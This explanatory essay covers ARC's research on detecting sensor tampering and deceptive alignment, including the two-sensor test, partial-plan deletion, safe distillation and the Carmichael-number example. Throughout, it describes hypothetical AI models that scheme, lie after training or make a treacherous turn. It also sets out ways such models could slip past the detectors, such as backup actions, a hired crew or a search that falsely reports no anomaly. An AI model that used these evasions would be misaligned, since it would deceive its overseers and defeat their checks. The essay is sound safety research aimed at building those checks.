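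Vaniver had partly anticipated this answer and doubted that it would extend to something like a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy. People know what a healthy patient looks like, but nobody has seen a Dyson sphere, so there is no trusted set of pictures of one. Xu's aim therefore helps only with outcomes that people have observed, or can describe through others they have observed, such as the electricity a Dyson sphere might supply.

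Christiano was more confident that ARC was working on the right problem than that its strategy for new situations would work. ELK is hard and worth solving even when new cases resemble old ones, and he doubted that anyone could say much about the harder version, where they don't, before addressing the easier one.

### Where two sensors' histories meet

If a detector has only a camera, it cannot distinguish which part of the causal history of the camera's reading is the diamond's presence and which part is how the diamond got there. ARC proposes adding another sensor and looking for the point where the causal histories of the two sensors' readings meet.

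Suppose the diamond sits on a scale. The camera shows a diamond because light reflected off the stone, and the scale shows the right weight because the stone is pressing on it. If we trace the causes of both readings back in time, the first one they share is the diamond being in place. Everything earlier, such as a locked door or a robber who stayed at home, affected both sensors through the diamond. The diamond being in place is thus the *latest common cause* of the two readings, both on a quiet night and after a clever defence. After tampering, the latest common cause is something else, perhaps the robber's decision to fool both sensors.

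To turn this into a test, Xu starts from the correlation between the sensors. With the diamond present half the time, both are on in 50% of trusted cases, not the 25% that independence would predict. Now take a new case in which both sensors are on. The detector looks for a sub-explanation that meets three conditions:

1. It accounts for nearly all of the correlation on the trusted set, say 99.9%.
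2. It accounts for the camera being on in the new case.
3. It accounts for the scale being on in the new case.

The detector flags the case if some sub-explanation meets all three conditions without accounting for *both* sensors being on together. The first condition alone would give Christiano's earlier rule. The other two are meant to make the sub-explanation include whatever new event led to the readings, so that the detector doesn't flag the case merely because the event is new.

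It is possible to explain why each sensor is on without explaining why both are, but only because an explanation, in ARC's sense, is a collection of separate deductions. "The camera is on and the scale is on, so both are on" is itself a deduction, and a sub-explanation may leave it out if the trusted set doesn't require it. When Filan checked that he had not misheard this claim, Xu agreed that it sounds absurd.

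For example, suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching on by mistake, independently of the other. Both then switch on by mistake in one in a million cases where the pedestal is empty. Since the pedestal is empty half the time, these double faults make up 0.00005% of all trusted cases, whereas the diamond turns both sensors on in 50%. A sub-explanation can therefore assume that the two faults never coincide and fail to explain only about a millionth of the trusted cases in which both sensors are on. But if both faults occur in the new case, the same assumption leaves the joint reading unexplained. Xu treats this mismatch as the reason for suspicion, because an AI that switches on both sensors itself would, in effect, be producing two rare faults at the same time.

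Suppose the trusted set had no robbers, and in the new case the AI builds a wall that stops one. A sub-explanation of why the scale still registers the diamond has to include the wall keeping the diamond in place, because the robber would otherwise have taken it. It also has to include the diamond turning on both sensors, since that accounts for nearly all of the correlation on the trusted set. Together, these imply that both sensors are on. The sub-explanation can't leave that conclusion out, so the detector accepts the wall.

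ARC describes the same reasoning in terms of which causal links a sub-explanation can drop.

| Link | Can a sub-explanation leave it out? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place, so the two sensors are on together | No | It accounts for the correlation on the trusted set |
| A clever defence works, so the diamond is in place | Not if the defence saved the diamond in the new case | Neither reading would have an explanation |
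| A robber tampers, so the camera looks good | Not if this happened in the new case | The camera's reading would have no explanation |
| A robber tampers, so the scale looks good | Not if this happened in the new case | The scale's reading would have no explanation |
| A robber tampers, so the two sensors are on together | Yes | Tampering accounts for almost none of the correlation on the trusted set |

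The same test could distinguish the glider gun's gliders from coincidences. Any explanation of the trusted A-B patterns has to include the fact that a glider which passes A and meets no debris goes on to reach B. An explanation of why B fires in the new case has to include a glider passing A with a clear path ahead. These two facts imply an A-B pattern, so the gun's glider passes the test. Two separate gliders still fail it, because an explanation can account for each sensor firing without implying the pattern.

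ARC is less sure about a glider that reaches B only because some machinery clears debris from its path. Whether it counts depends on how the scientists specify gliders. If they define them by the exact delay of 100 steps, this glider is more likely to count, because ordinary gliding still causes the delay even though the machinery is the reason the glider survived.

The method depends on what it means to explain a correlation in a single case, but correlations are properties of many cases. Xu therefore replaces the correlation with the statement that both sensors are on. However, if an explanation implies that the camera is certainly on and that the scale is certainly on, then by the ordinary rules of probability both are certainly on, and there is nothing left to explain. The detector needs a measure of explanation that depends on which deductions someone has made, even when the missing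 one is obvious. ARC thought that cumulant propagation might provide such a measure but did not know whether other kinds of explanation could. As of 2022, it had mostly put the method aside until it knew more about explanations.

### Walls or sensors for a dollar a lever

Xu gave Filan a small example in which tampering is the cheaper choice. A robber is coming, which never happened in the trusted set, and the AI controls five levers. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 turns on the camera's "diamond present" signal, and lever 5 does the same for the scale. All levers start off, and flipping one costs $1. We assume the predictor is honest and correctly forecasts what each combination will do.

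Of the 32 combinations, 11 turn on both sensors, and the robber gets the diamond in seven of those. A search for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors will return levers 4 and 5, which cost $2, rather than the wall, which costs $3.

| Levers flipped | Cost | Diamond | Sensors | Verdict of the two-sensor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Stolen | Both off | No test needed, since the plan looks bad |
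| 4 | $1 | Stolen | Only the camera is on | No test needed, since the sensors disagree |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | Stolen | Both on | Flag |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | Safe | Both on | Accept |
| All five | $5 | Safe | Both on | Flag, on a strict reading |

A detector that flags everything new would reject both the wall and the tampering, leaving the AI with no plan. The two-sensor test rejects levers 4 and 5 because a sub-explanation can use lever 4 to explain the camera and lever 5 to explain the scale, without including the levers' joint effect. A sub-explanation can't separate the wall's effects on the two sensors in this way, because the wall affects them only through the diamond.

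Xu said it didn't really matter whether the AI also flipped levers 4 and 5 after building the wall. The diamond is safe either way. But if the detector searches for any sub-explanation that meets the conditions, it can ignore the wall and explain each sensor by its own lever. It will then flag a plan that protects the diamond. This false alarm does little harm here, because a plan that only builds the wall is still available and costs $2 less. It would matter more if something outside the AI's control interfered with the sensors while the AI was protecting the diamond.

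### One cause behind both readings

Filan suggested that tampering might have a single cause too. Suppose the AI is good at whatever it tries to do and wants the sensors to show a diamond. This goal explains both why the camera is on and why the scale is on. A sub-explanation that uses the goal would seem to explain both readings together, just as the diamond does, so the tampering would pass.

Xu answered that the mechanisms have to be more detailed, because the AI wanting something doesn't imply that a particular action will bring it about. An explanation has to cover how the action changed the camera and, separately, how it changed the scale. The trusted set permits a sub-explanation based on the assumption that these two effects never occur together. Xu was unsure how accurate this answer was and called the area confusing. There is a strong intuition that "the AI wanted it, so it happened"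 is a valid reason.

The harder version of Filan's objection involves a physical common cause. Suppose both sensors send their readings through one cable, and a sixth lever connects that cable to a recording of a quiet night. ARC's scheme treats the lever's effect on the camera, its effect on the scale and its contribution to their correlation as separate links. The trusted set contains no such recordings, so a sub-explanation can drop the last link, and the detector flags the lever. A common cause alone therefore does not make the test fail. The test does fail if the explanation contains only one indivisible step, "the recording plays, so both sensors show a diamond", because anything that explains one reading then explains both.

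The test also fails if a fault in the cable already caused, say, 0.5% of the trusted cases where both sensors were on. Like the alarm's flat batteries, that fault would be too common to leave out, and a thief who triggered it would pass the test. Putting the sensors on separate cables would avoid this.

Forgeries are also difficult to detect, because a replica on the pedestal is a single object that produces both the camera image and the scale reading. The test can still flag the replica if the explanation treats appearance and weight separately, since the forger had to match each of them. A sub-explanation could then use the matching appearance to explain the camera image and the matching weight to explain the scale reading, and leave out the fact that the forger matched both. But if the explanation is only that an object with a diamond's appearance and weight is on the pedestal, the replica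 fits it as well as the diamond does. Ignoring how the object got there makes forgeries harder to detect, because an object's history is often the best evidence that it is a forgery.

### When the AI improves the sensors

A wall affects events before the point where the sensors' histories meet, but a better camera affects events after it, where Xu wants everything to happen in the normal way. The two-sensor test therefore still gives false positives when an AI improves the sensors, as Filan worried.

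Suppose the AI fits a new kind of lens to the camera, and the camera correctly shows the diamond through it. A sub-explanation has to include the new lens to account for the camera's reading. But the correlation in the trusted set came about through the old lens, so the sub-explanation need not include the correlation through the new one. The detector can then explain the camera and the scale separately and flag the case. Whether it does so depends, again, on how detailed the explanation is. An explanation that includes only the fact that light from the diamond reaches the camera covers both lenses.

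An upgrade that only makes the sensors more reliable should cause less trouble. If better wiring reduces the camera's faults from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the two sensors will agree more often. But the detector judges one case at a time, and when the diamond is there, the diamond turns on both sensors in the same way as before.

Filan pointed out that almost any good thing an AI does might improve the sensors, for instance by making electronics more reliable or helping people think more clearly. Filan suggested limiting this by stopping the explanation at the fact that humans keep the sensors working and chose the upgrades. This fits Xu's preference for leaving upgrades to people and collecting a new trusted set after each one. But the suggestion doesn't cover improvements that nobody chose, such as an observer who notices more because the AI has cured an illness.

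### Carrying out only part of the plan

ARC's more recent proposal, which Matolcsi described in 2025, relies on a different property of tampering. A robber who fools only one of two cameras leaves them showing different things. An honest defence that is only half carried out doesn't make the cameras disagree. The AI may leave the door unlocked and the robber may take the diamond, but every camera will then show an empty pedestal.

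The owner could use this difference if the predictor can forecast the result of any part of a plan. The detector would remove some of the AI's proposed actions, use the predictor to forecast what the sensors would show, and repeat this for other parts of the plan. If the forecast sensor readings for any part contradict one another, the detector flags the whole plan. Nobody has to carry out the partial plans.

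In the lever example, the wall needs levers 1, 2 and 3. Pulling all, some or none of them gives eight combinations. Pulling all three turns both sensors on, and the other seven combinations leave both off, so the sensors always match. The tampering plan uses two levers, which gives four combinations, and in two of those one sensor is on while the other is off. A detector could flag the tampering plan by this mismatch without knowing what the levers do. It would also accept the nanobot defence if leaving out some of the nanobots only made the AI more likely to lose the battle.

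This proposal is similar to the two-sensor method, which Matolcsi regards as its precursor. In both, the detector removes something and checks whether the sensors are still correlated. The two-sensor method removes deductions from an explanation, whereas the newer proposal, as Matolcsi understood it, removes actions from a plan.

Matolcsi calls this a clever idea that might be useful in some cases but raises four objections. The most important is that nobody knows how to do it. If the AI wrote its plans in English, one could delete half the sentences and see how the forecast changed. But the plans may be in an internal code that people can't read, where it is unclear what counts as one action. Even then, Matolcsi expects that fairly crude deletions or adding random noise to a model's activations might reveal some tampering, and supports such experiments. They don't need ARC's theory of explanations,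 though. The proposal seemed to Matolcsi like something ARC added after realising that its original plan didn't work for new situations.

Another problem is that the number of possible parts doubles with each action, so a plan with 30 actions has over a billion. Matolcsi is not very worried and expects an efficient search would probably work. Simple cases support this view. Suppose a plan fools ten cameras with one action each while a robber takes the diamond. If the detector keeps or removes each action at random, the cameras all agree only when it keeps all ten actions or none. This happens about 0.2% of the time, so one random attempt would nearly always expose the tampering.

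Random deletion works less well when fooling a camera takes several steps. If fooling each of two cameras takes five essential actions, a random selection of actions leaves exactly one camera fooled only about 6% of the time. Removing one action at a time works better, because each removal leaves one camera fooled and the other not, and it takes at most ten forecasts. An AI that knew about the test could add backup actions so that no single removal mattered, and the detector would then have to search through larger deletions.

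The AI can also avoid the test by hiring a crew to tamper with the cameras or building another AI to do it. Hiring the crew may be a single action. Both cameras would then show the theft if the detector removes that action and the diamond if it doesn't, so they would never disagree. This is the single-cause objection again. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC would answer similarly, by removing parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. The explanation would state separately that the crew will tamper with one camera and that they will tamper with the other, and dropping one of these statements would produce a contradiction.

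Matolcsi could not see how such removals would work in general. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the forecast sensors would still agree if the detector removed gravity from the explanation. It is also unclear whether the explanation would include the two cameras at all, or just the fact that the crew will do what the AI paid them to do.

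In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the researcher who had returned to ARC concedes part of a related point, which is that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, both the owner and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new system is aligned. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will solve this problem for the systems it builds, any more than it promises that the AI will succeed at other hard tasks. This is a reasonable limit on what ARC's methods have to achieve, but it doesn't help a detector recognise that a hired crew will tamper with the cameras.

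Matolcsi's remaining objection is that the robber may also tamper with the sensors. Suppose the robber plans to take the diamond and fool both cameras, and the AI responds with three actions, guarding the diamond, the first camera and the second camera. If it carries out all three, the diamond is safe and both cameras work. If it guards only the first camera, the robber takes the diamond, the first camera shows an empty pedestal, and the second shows a fake image of the diamond. Because the sensors disagree in this case, the detector flags the AI's full plan, even though that plan was honest.

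In this example, two of the plan's eight parts produce a contradiction, so a thorough search will always find one. The owner could not avoid the problem by telling the AI to leave the cameras unguarded, because then the robber could fool them. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. Matolcsi considers it somewhat serious but less worrying than the lack of any method for carrying out the proposal. But it is a large gap for a vault that faces capable robbers, because protecting the sensors is part of the AI's job.

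Jacob Hilton of ARC replied to Matolcsi in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Hilton counted false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection among the three most worrying objections, and thought Matolcsi had presented all three fairly. Hilton offered no new solution but reported that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them all. Meanwhile, ARC was concentrating on the more limited goal of heuristic arguments for neural networks. Hilton saw anomaly detection mainly as a way to show that such arguments would be useful and to refine ARC's plans, and expected the details to change.

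## Catching a model that behaves well only during training

The danger discussed so far comes mainly from plans that fool the cameras while the predictor forecasts honestly. But the predictor might also answer truthfully throughout training only because this serves some aim of its own, then start lying once lies serve that aim better. AI safety researchers call this *deceptive alignment*, and the switch to lying a *treacherous turn*.

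In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano suggests that a detector for tampered cameras might also catch a model that behaves well only during training. Xu told Filan that the two problems are less different than people had thought, because in both the AI stops choosing its actions by the mechanism it used in training. Even a detector that flags everything new might be good enough to catch such a model if people have time to inspect each flag, so Xu expected it to handle deceptive alignment, or at least part of the problem.

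### Beliefs in training, strategy afterwards

Christiano imagines a network that developers train to predict videos, but that wants as many paperclips as possible. During training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so it uses its knowledge of the world to make accurate predictions. After release it decides that deliberately wrong predictions would help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips.

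Christiano looks at what makes the model's answers vary, because the same parts of the network produce both behaviours and a detector can't just look for a part that was never active before. During training the model always decides to be honest, so its answers vary only because it believes different things about different videos. Once it starts lying, its answers vary because different lies are useful in different situations.

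In the comments on ARC's post, Vikrant Varma objected that the deceptive reasoning is a cause of the model's good answers in training, so a full explanation of those answers would include it. The later lies might then seem to happen for the normal reason. Christiano replied that a sub-explanation can replace a decision with the result it always had in training. If the model considers whether to tell the truth or lie, and always chooses the truth in training, a sub-explanation that assumes this choice accounts for every training answer but not for the later lies.

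In the vault, this would work as follows for a model that has to say whether the diamond is still there.

| Case | What the model believes | Its decision | Its answer | Answer with the decision fixed at "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The diamond is there | Truth | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training | The diamond is gone | Truth | "No" | "No" |
| After the turn | The diamond is gone | Say whatever helps | "Yes" | "No" |
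| After the turn | The diamond is there | Say whatever helps | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The detector flags the third case because the last two columns disagree. With this sub-explanation, it doesn't flag the fourth case, where the useful answer happens to be true. That answer does no harm, but the owner doesn't learn that the model no longer chooses its answers as it did in training.

The method also requires the model to have been honest on nearly all of the trusted set. Suppose ε, the share of the behaviour that a sub-explanation may leave out, is 0.1%, but the model told small lies that nobody noticed in 0.5% of the trusted cases. A sub-explanation that fixes the decision at "truth" then accounts for only 99.5% of the model's answers, less than the required 99.9%. Every acceptable sub-explanation therefore has to keep the decision, and the same decision can also explain a later betrayal, so the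 betrayal may not be flagged as an anomaly. This is why Matolcsi worries about small harms that nobody notices.

Christiano expects the approach to cover stranger failures as well. For example, an honest predictor might believe that it is inside a simulation whose creators want to influence predictors like it. It would forecast normally most of the time, but at a crucial moment it might predict that the creators will interfere. This predictor would behave like a deceptive one even though it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and the detector should flag it for the same reason.

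### The model that waits for day 50

Filan asked Xu about an AI that makes the same plan every day, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. Each day it checks the date and does what the plan requires. Filan wasn't sure that day 50 would count as an anomaly, since the AI goes through the same steps as on any other day.

Xu answered by supposing that training covers only days 1 to 40 and asking why the system never harms anyone in that time. The code doesn't make this obvious, because it contains an instruction to kill everyone if the day is not below 50. An adequate explanation needs three steps:

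1. The system checks whether the day is below 50.
2. If it is, the system behaves well.
3. In training, the day is always below 50.

The good behaviour doesn't follow without the third step. That step is false on day 50, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector flags the case. The detector can do this without predicting what the system will do when the check fails, because it only has to detect that a check with a constant result in training now has a different one.

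Whether the detector raises a false alarm depends on the wording of the explanation's third step. If that step is that the check always succeeds, day 45 passes, as it should. If it is that the day is never above 40, the detector wrongly flags day 41.

Xu pointed out that the same reasoning also flags harmless changes. If every training example comes from before 2024, the fact that the date is before 2024 is as constant during training as the result of the day-50 check. Filan recalled that users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had argued with it about whether the year was 2023. A new date can affect a conversation in many ways, so the detector can't simply ignore it.

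Suppose a model works out people's ages by subtracting their year of birth from the current year, which is 2023 in every trusted case. In 2024 it uses the same subtraction and correctly says that someone born in 1990 turns 34. But a sub-explanation that fixes the year at 2023 accounts for all the trusted answers and gives 33 in the new case, so Christiano's rule flags the correct answer. The false alarm comes from replacing a value that was constant in the trusted cases with its usual result, which is also how the detector catches a model that behaves well only during training.

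Developers can remove this false alarm by varying the year. If 1% of the trusted cases come from other years and the model's answers in them depend on the year, fixing the year at 2023 leaves out more than the 0.1% that the rule allows. But this works only for facts that developers think of and can vary. In Xu's more general example, a deceptive model constantly checks whether it could get away with murder, and in training the answer is always no. A developer can't safely give it real cases where the answer is yes.

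### One reason all along

Matolcsi doubts that a schemer, a model that behaves well only to gain power later, ever changes its reason for acting. It always does what is most useful for gaining power in the long term, which means being helpful in training and betraying its users later. The researcher Oliver Daniels-Koch has made the same objection. As with Filan's chess learner, a definition of "the same reason" broad enough to cover this whole strategy misses the betrayal, and a much narrower one flags too many harmless cases. Matolcsi allows that some definition might avoid both problems, but never understood why ARC believes one has to exist.

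ARC has a fairly good answer to the worry about broad reasons. Under Christiano's rule, a single sufficiently complete sub-explanation that fails is enough for a flag, so there is no need to choose between a broad explanation and a narrow one. The betrayal goes unflagged only if no such sub-explanation is available, and one can be available even if the model has the same aim throughout.

Suppose a schemer lies whenever its chance of getting away with it is above 10%, and in training that chance is never above 0.1%. Fixing the chance at its training average doesn't change any of its training answers. When the real chance reaches 50%, the model lies, but the version with the fixed chance still tells the truth.

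This answer assumes that the explanation represents the chance of success separately from the rest of the model's reasoning. Examining one neuron at a time would not achieve that. Winer of ARC notes that no single neuron can be deceptively aligned, because deception depends on how a model's components interact. An explanation therefore has to divide the model into pieces that are simple and can't "conspire" with one another. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* provides some encouraging evidence from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. Simple linear methods could detect from these models' activations whether a prompt would make them defect, but it remained unclear whether deception that arises naturally would be as easy to detect.

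One commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues, by analogy with training, that an explanation would include the scheming. Training somehow sorts out which facts a model should memorise, such as "Obama" following "Barack", and which, such as apples falling down, it should derive from more general ones. If the search for explanations sorts facts the same way, it won't treat "the model acts deceptively" as a basic fact, because a deceptive model works out when to deceive.

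A commenter in the thread rejects the analogy. They argue that training can succeed without removing scheming, but the explanation must reliably cover scheming even where it doesn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on the countless other details that don't affect performance either. In 2026 the researcher who had returned to ARC answered that explanations no longer need to be selective, because ARC now wants them to capture all the structure a model has learned. That would include a plan for betrayal, but finding such an explanation is a more ambitious task.

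The disagreement comes down to three questions.

| Question | What ARC needs | What would support the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Can the explanation separate the decision to be honest from the rest of the model's reasoning? | Yes | The decision is inseparable from everything else the model does |
| Did the decision come out the same way on the trusted set? | Yes, apart from a share of cases below ε | The model was already committing small betrayals |
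| How many harmless facts are also constant in training? | Few enough for people to vary them or inspect the flags | So many that false alarms are routine |

The objection holds if the answer to any of the three questions is unfavourable to ARC. The last question is the hardest for ARC, because the example of the year shows that ARC's rule can produce false alarms even when the explanation is perfect.

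### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC often studies an easier task, *safe distillation*, where it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a trusted model T that is very slow, perhaps because it writes out long chains of reasoning, and a fast model U that gives similar answers in training but might be a schemer. The detector has to flag when U's answer differs from the one T would have given, without running T.

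Spot checks with T would not be enough. If developers can run T on only one input in a thousand, they will soon discover a model that often gives wrong answers, but a schemer that betrays them only once has a 99.9% chance of escaping the check.

*Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* describes how ARC would use explanations for this task. It relies on a hypothetical program, G, that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best estimate. Developers first look for a set of arguments Π that explains why the two models agree on the training data D, meaning that

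G(E[‖U(x) − T(x)‖²] | Π)

is small, where x is a random input from D. For a new input x*, they run only U and record its internal computation. They then calculate

G(T(x*) | Π, the computation of U on x*),

which is an estimate of the trusted model's answer. If the reason for the agreement still holds, the estimate should be close to U's own answer. A large gap is a warning.

This can work because U may have what it needs to give the right answer even when it lies. In the vault, U might answer "yes" while its internal state represents the diamond as gone. If the two models agreed in training because U reported what it believed, G should use that belief and estimate that T would answer "no". Developers would then get a usable answer as well as the warning that anomaly detection is meant to provide. If U lies without first working out where the diamond is, there may be no belief to read. The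 detector could still flag the case but might be unable to recover T's answer.

Matolcsi agrees that the task is easier to define but doubts that having T makes it easier to solve. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC had a vague plan to find parts of U and T that play equivalent roles, and so locate the parts of U that predict T's answer.

In Matolcsi's counterexample, U is a very good chess program and T is an exhaustive search, which examines every possible continuation of the game. T's running time grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. U often picks the same move as T but uses a quite different process, and Matolcsi can't imagine matching U's neural activations to parts of the search. Without such a match, it is unclear how to explain why the two agree or how to detect that U has deliberately played a bad move.

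The objection is a convincing argument against matching the two models part by part, but it doesn't show that the bad move is undetectable. If U rates moves before choosing one, throwing the game might mean choosing a move it rated poorly, and a detector could detect that from U alone. This detector wouldn't use the trusted search, which supports Matolcsi's complaint that assuming T exists doesn't help much. We would also need some reason to think that U's ratings usually agree with the search.

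Chess is still a fair test of ARC's approach. The agreement between a chess program and an exhaustive search is purely computational, so under ARC's current position it must have an explanation.

Matolcsi is almost as pessimistic about more realistic cases. U might answer in a single pass through its network while T reasons at length in words, and it is unclear which parts of one process would correspond to which parts of the other. If the models can also search the web or consult people, the explanation has to include facts about how those sources behave. In its 2026 reply, ARC accepts this last point and counts the accuracy of a calculator among the facts about the outside world that it would learn from data.

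### What a flag allows

Filan suggested that a detector could catch a model while it is still planning to kill everyone. That requires checking each output before it takes effect. Matolcsi notes that a model that knows it is no longer under constant supervision may not bother to hide a theft. People might then find out only after the damage is done.

When the detector raises a flag, people can block the output, shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Xu describes taking the AI offline and giving it negative reward for what it did, but found what happens next "a bit confusing". Retraining on a single case may not remove the aim behind the behavior, because the model might learn only that this particular opportunity was a bad one.

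As in the meteor example, a flag isn't enough if the shutdown could cause a catastrophe or if people can't judge the flagged case. If they can't judge it, they also have nothing reliable to retrain the model on.

A slow betrayal may also be hard to stop in time. *EIS VIII an engineer's understanding of deception* records Charlie Steiner's observation that backdoored models in experiments usually misbehave as soon as they see the trigger, whereas a treacherous turn might consist of gradually acquiring power. If no single step looks very different from the trusted cases, the detector may not clearly flag the model until it is already hard to shut down.

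Steiner also worried that if the detector is a second AI that judges whether the first is reasoning normally, people might need a third to judge the second. Christiano replied that the detector is supposed to be only a search for explanations, not a second AI, and that a program can check any explanation it finds.

This makes it easy to verify a flag, but not to verify a pass. If the search reports no failing sub-explanation, there is nothing to check, so an untrustworthy search could let a betrayal through by reporting that it found none. Christiano doesn't expect to run the search with the same AI techniques that produced the model, and agrees that doing so would raise the problem of deception again.

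## Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

ARC's plan assumes that when a forecast shows the diamond for an abnormal reason, some reasonably fast test can detect the difference. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for a case in which no such test exists, and his hardest example comes from number theory.

### A composite number that looks prime

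The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a smaller than n, and n passes if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Every prime passes for every choice of a, and nearly all composite numbers fail for some choice. The MIT lecture notes *Primality proving* (2025) give the example of 341, or 11 · 31, which passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, because 3³⁴¹ leaves a remainder of 168 rather than 3.

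The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every a. The smallest is 561:

561 = 3 · 11 · 17, and 560 = 2 · 280 = 10 · 56 = 16 · 35.

If a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So a² leaves 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. (If one of the primes does divide a, then a and a⁵⁶¹ both leave 0 when divided by that prime.) Numbers that leave the same remainders when divided by 3, 11 and 17 also leave the same remainder when divided by 561, so 561 passes.

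A prime passes for the much simpler reason that it has no smaller prime factors. The number 561 passes because three separate divisibility conditions happen to hold at once. Such coincidences are very rare. There are 20,138,200 Carmichael numbers below 10²¹, and about a trillion times as many primes.

The Miller–Rabin test shows that 561 is composite by checking the intermediate steps of the calculation. Since 560 = 16 · 35, it starts from 2³⁵ and keeps squaring.

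| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The Fermat test uses only the last row, which is the same as it would be for a prime. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 and its square leaves 1, so 67 is a square root of 1. For a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is composite. The extra root also reveals two factors. Since 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 · 68 but divides neither 66 nor 68, it must share a factor with each, and these are 33 and 17. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible choices of a show that it is composite, so the chance that ten random choices all fail is less than one in a million.

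### The same problem in the vault

Each part of the example has a counterpart in sensor tampering.

| Prime numbers | The vault |
|---|---|
| The Fermat test | The predictor's forecast of what the cameras will show |
| A prime, which passes | A plan that protects the diamond, which then appears on camera |
| A Carmichael number, which also passes | A plan that tampers with the cameras, so that a diamond appears |
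| An extra condition on the number | Whatever else the search requires of a plan |
| The Miller–Rabin test | The detector ARC wants |

Suppose people notice that some numbers pass the Fermat test, form the concept "prime" to explain this, and use the test to search for a prime with some extra property. On random numbers, they would almost never mistake a composite for a prime. But if they search for a multiple of 17 larger than 17, no prime qualifies, and the search returns 561, which passes the test but is composite. Similarly, if the robbers are so good that no plan can protect the diamond, every plan that looks good involves tampering.

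People have the Miller–Rabin test, but Christiano asks what would happen if gradient descent could find a predictor that resembled the Fermat test and nobody could find anything that resembled Miller–Rabin. The predictor would correctly forecast that tampering leads to a picture of a diamond, but nothing in its computation would show whether the diamond was there, so it couldn't answer that question honestly even if it were trying to. Christiano accepts that one might not call this a failure to elicit knowledge, since in a sense the predictor has none. But the AI would still choose plans that disempower people, and he doesn't want to dismiss that danger because of how a vague word like "knowledge" is defined.

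One reader objected that this is an ordinary gap in the model's abilities, which developers could fix by adding Carmichael numbers to the training data. Christiano replied that he is worried about an AI that can already predict which numbers will pass by running the test, and so can search until it finds one that passes. Extra data helps only if there is a better test for the model to learn.

### Can a fast test always tell them apart?

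ARC's "plan A" in 2022 was to show that an efficient test can always distinguish two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Christiano has sketched what a counterexample would look like. A function f outputs 0 or 1, and an argument shows that it outputs 1 at least 10% of the time, because some condition φ holds for 10% of inputs and f always outputs 1 when φ holds. No equally simple argument proves this without using φ, yet no efficient test can determine whether φ holds for a particular input.

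For the Fermat test, φ is "n is prime". About one number in 48 near 10²¹ is prime, and Christiano knew of no way to show that numbers pass the test about that often without first showing how common primes are. The example fails as a counterexample only because a fast test for φ exists.

He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no counterexample, and it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without leaving any detectable trace. But a claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory and much else, so it would be surprising if it were true. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms". Without a definition, people can hardly search for a counterexample, and they can easily exclude an awkward case by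 changing what the term means.

Determinants provide another test case. The determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. With rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), it is 12 − 12 = 0 because the two products cancel. With rows (2, 3) and (0, 0), it is also 0, but because both products are 0. Replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers distinguishes the two cases, since the first determinant almost certainly becomes nonzero while the second stays 0. This also works for matrices too large for anyone to list the products.

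This repair is attractive because it is mechanical. It reruns the same calculation with part of it randomised, which requires no new discoveries about matrices. Christiano would like a similar short instruction that turns the Fermat test into a reliable one. Ideally the instruction would need fewer parameters than the Fermat test, so that learning it would be no harder than learning the test.

The most promising route Christiano saw was a test that replaces the number a with a polynomial. If n is prime, every coefficient of (1 + X)ⁿ except the first and last is a multiple of n. For n = 561, the coefficient of X³ is 561 · 560 · 559 / 6, which leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561. The change to the Fermat test looks small, but there is no obvious way to find it automatically. People had the Fermat test for a long time before they found fast, reliable tests in the 1970s. A general method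 for strengthening tests would have to find such tests without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano called a tall order.

### A test that exists and a test anyone can find

The researcher Joe Benton pointed out in a comment that "telling mechanisms apart" could mean either that a fast test exists for each model, or that a fast program can produce such a test for any model. A vault owner needs the program, because a test is no use if nobody can find it.

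Christiano agreed but thought no program could always do this from the model alone. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if either A or B is true, and someone scrambles it so that nobody can see A or B inside. A test that unscrambles the circuit and checks A and B still exists, but finding it could be infeasible. He therefore proposed a weaker requirement in which the program also gets a hint, roughly one that is no harder to learn than the model.

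| Claim | Fermat test | Scrambled circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A fast test exists | Yes, Miller–Rabin | Yes, unscramble it and check A and B |
| A program can find the test from the model alone | No known general method | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions |
| A program can find it with a hint that is no harder to learn than the model | Unknown | Yes, the hint is the key to the scrambling |

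Benton suspected that a fast test does not always exist, but thought people would have no chance of aligning an AI that might tamper unless there is a fast test for tampering. He was therefore optimistic that some special feature of tampering makes it easier to detect.

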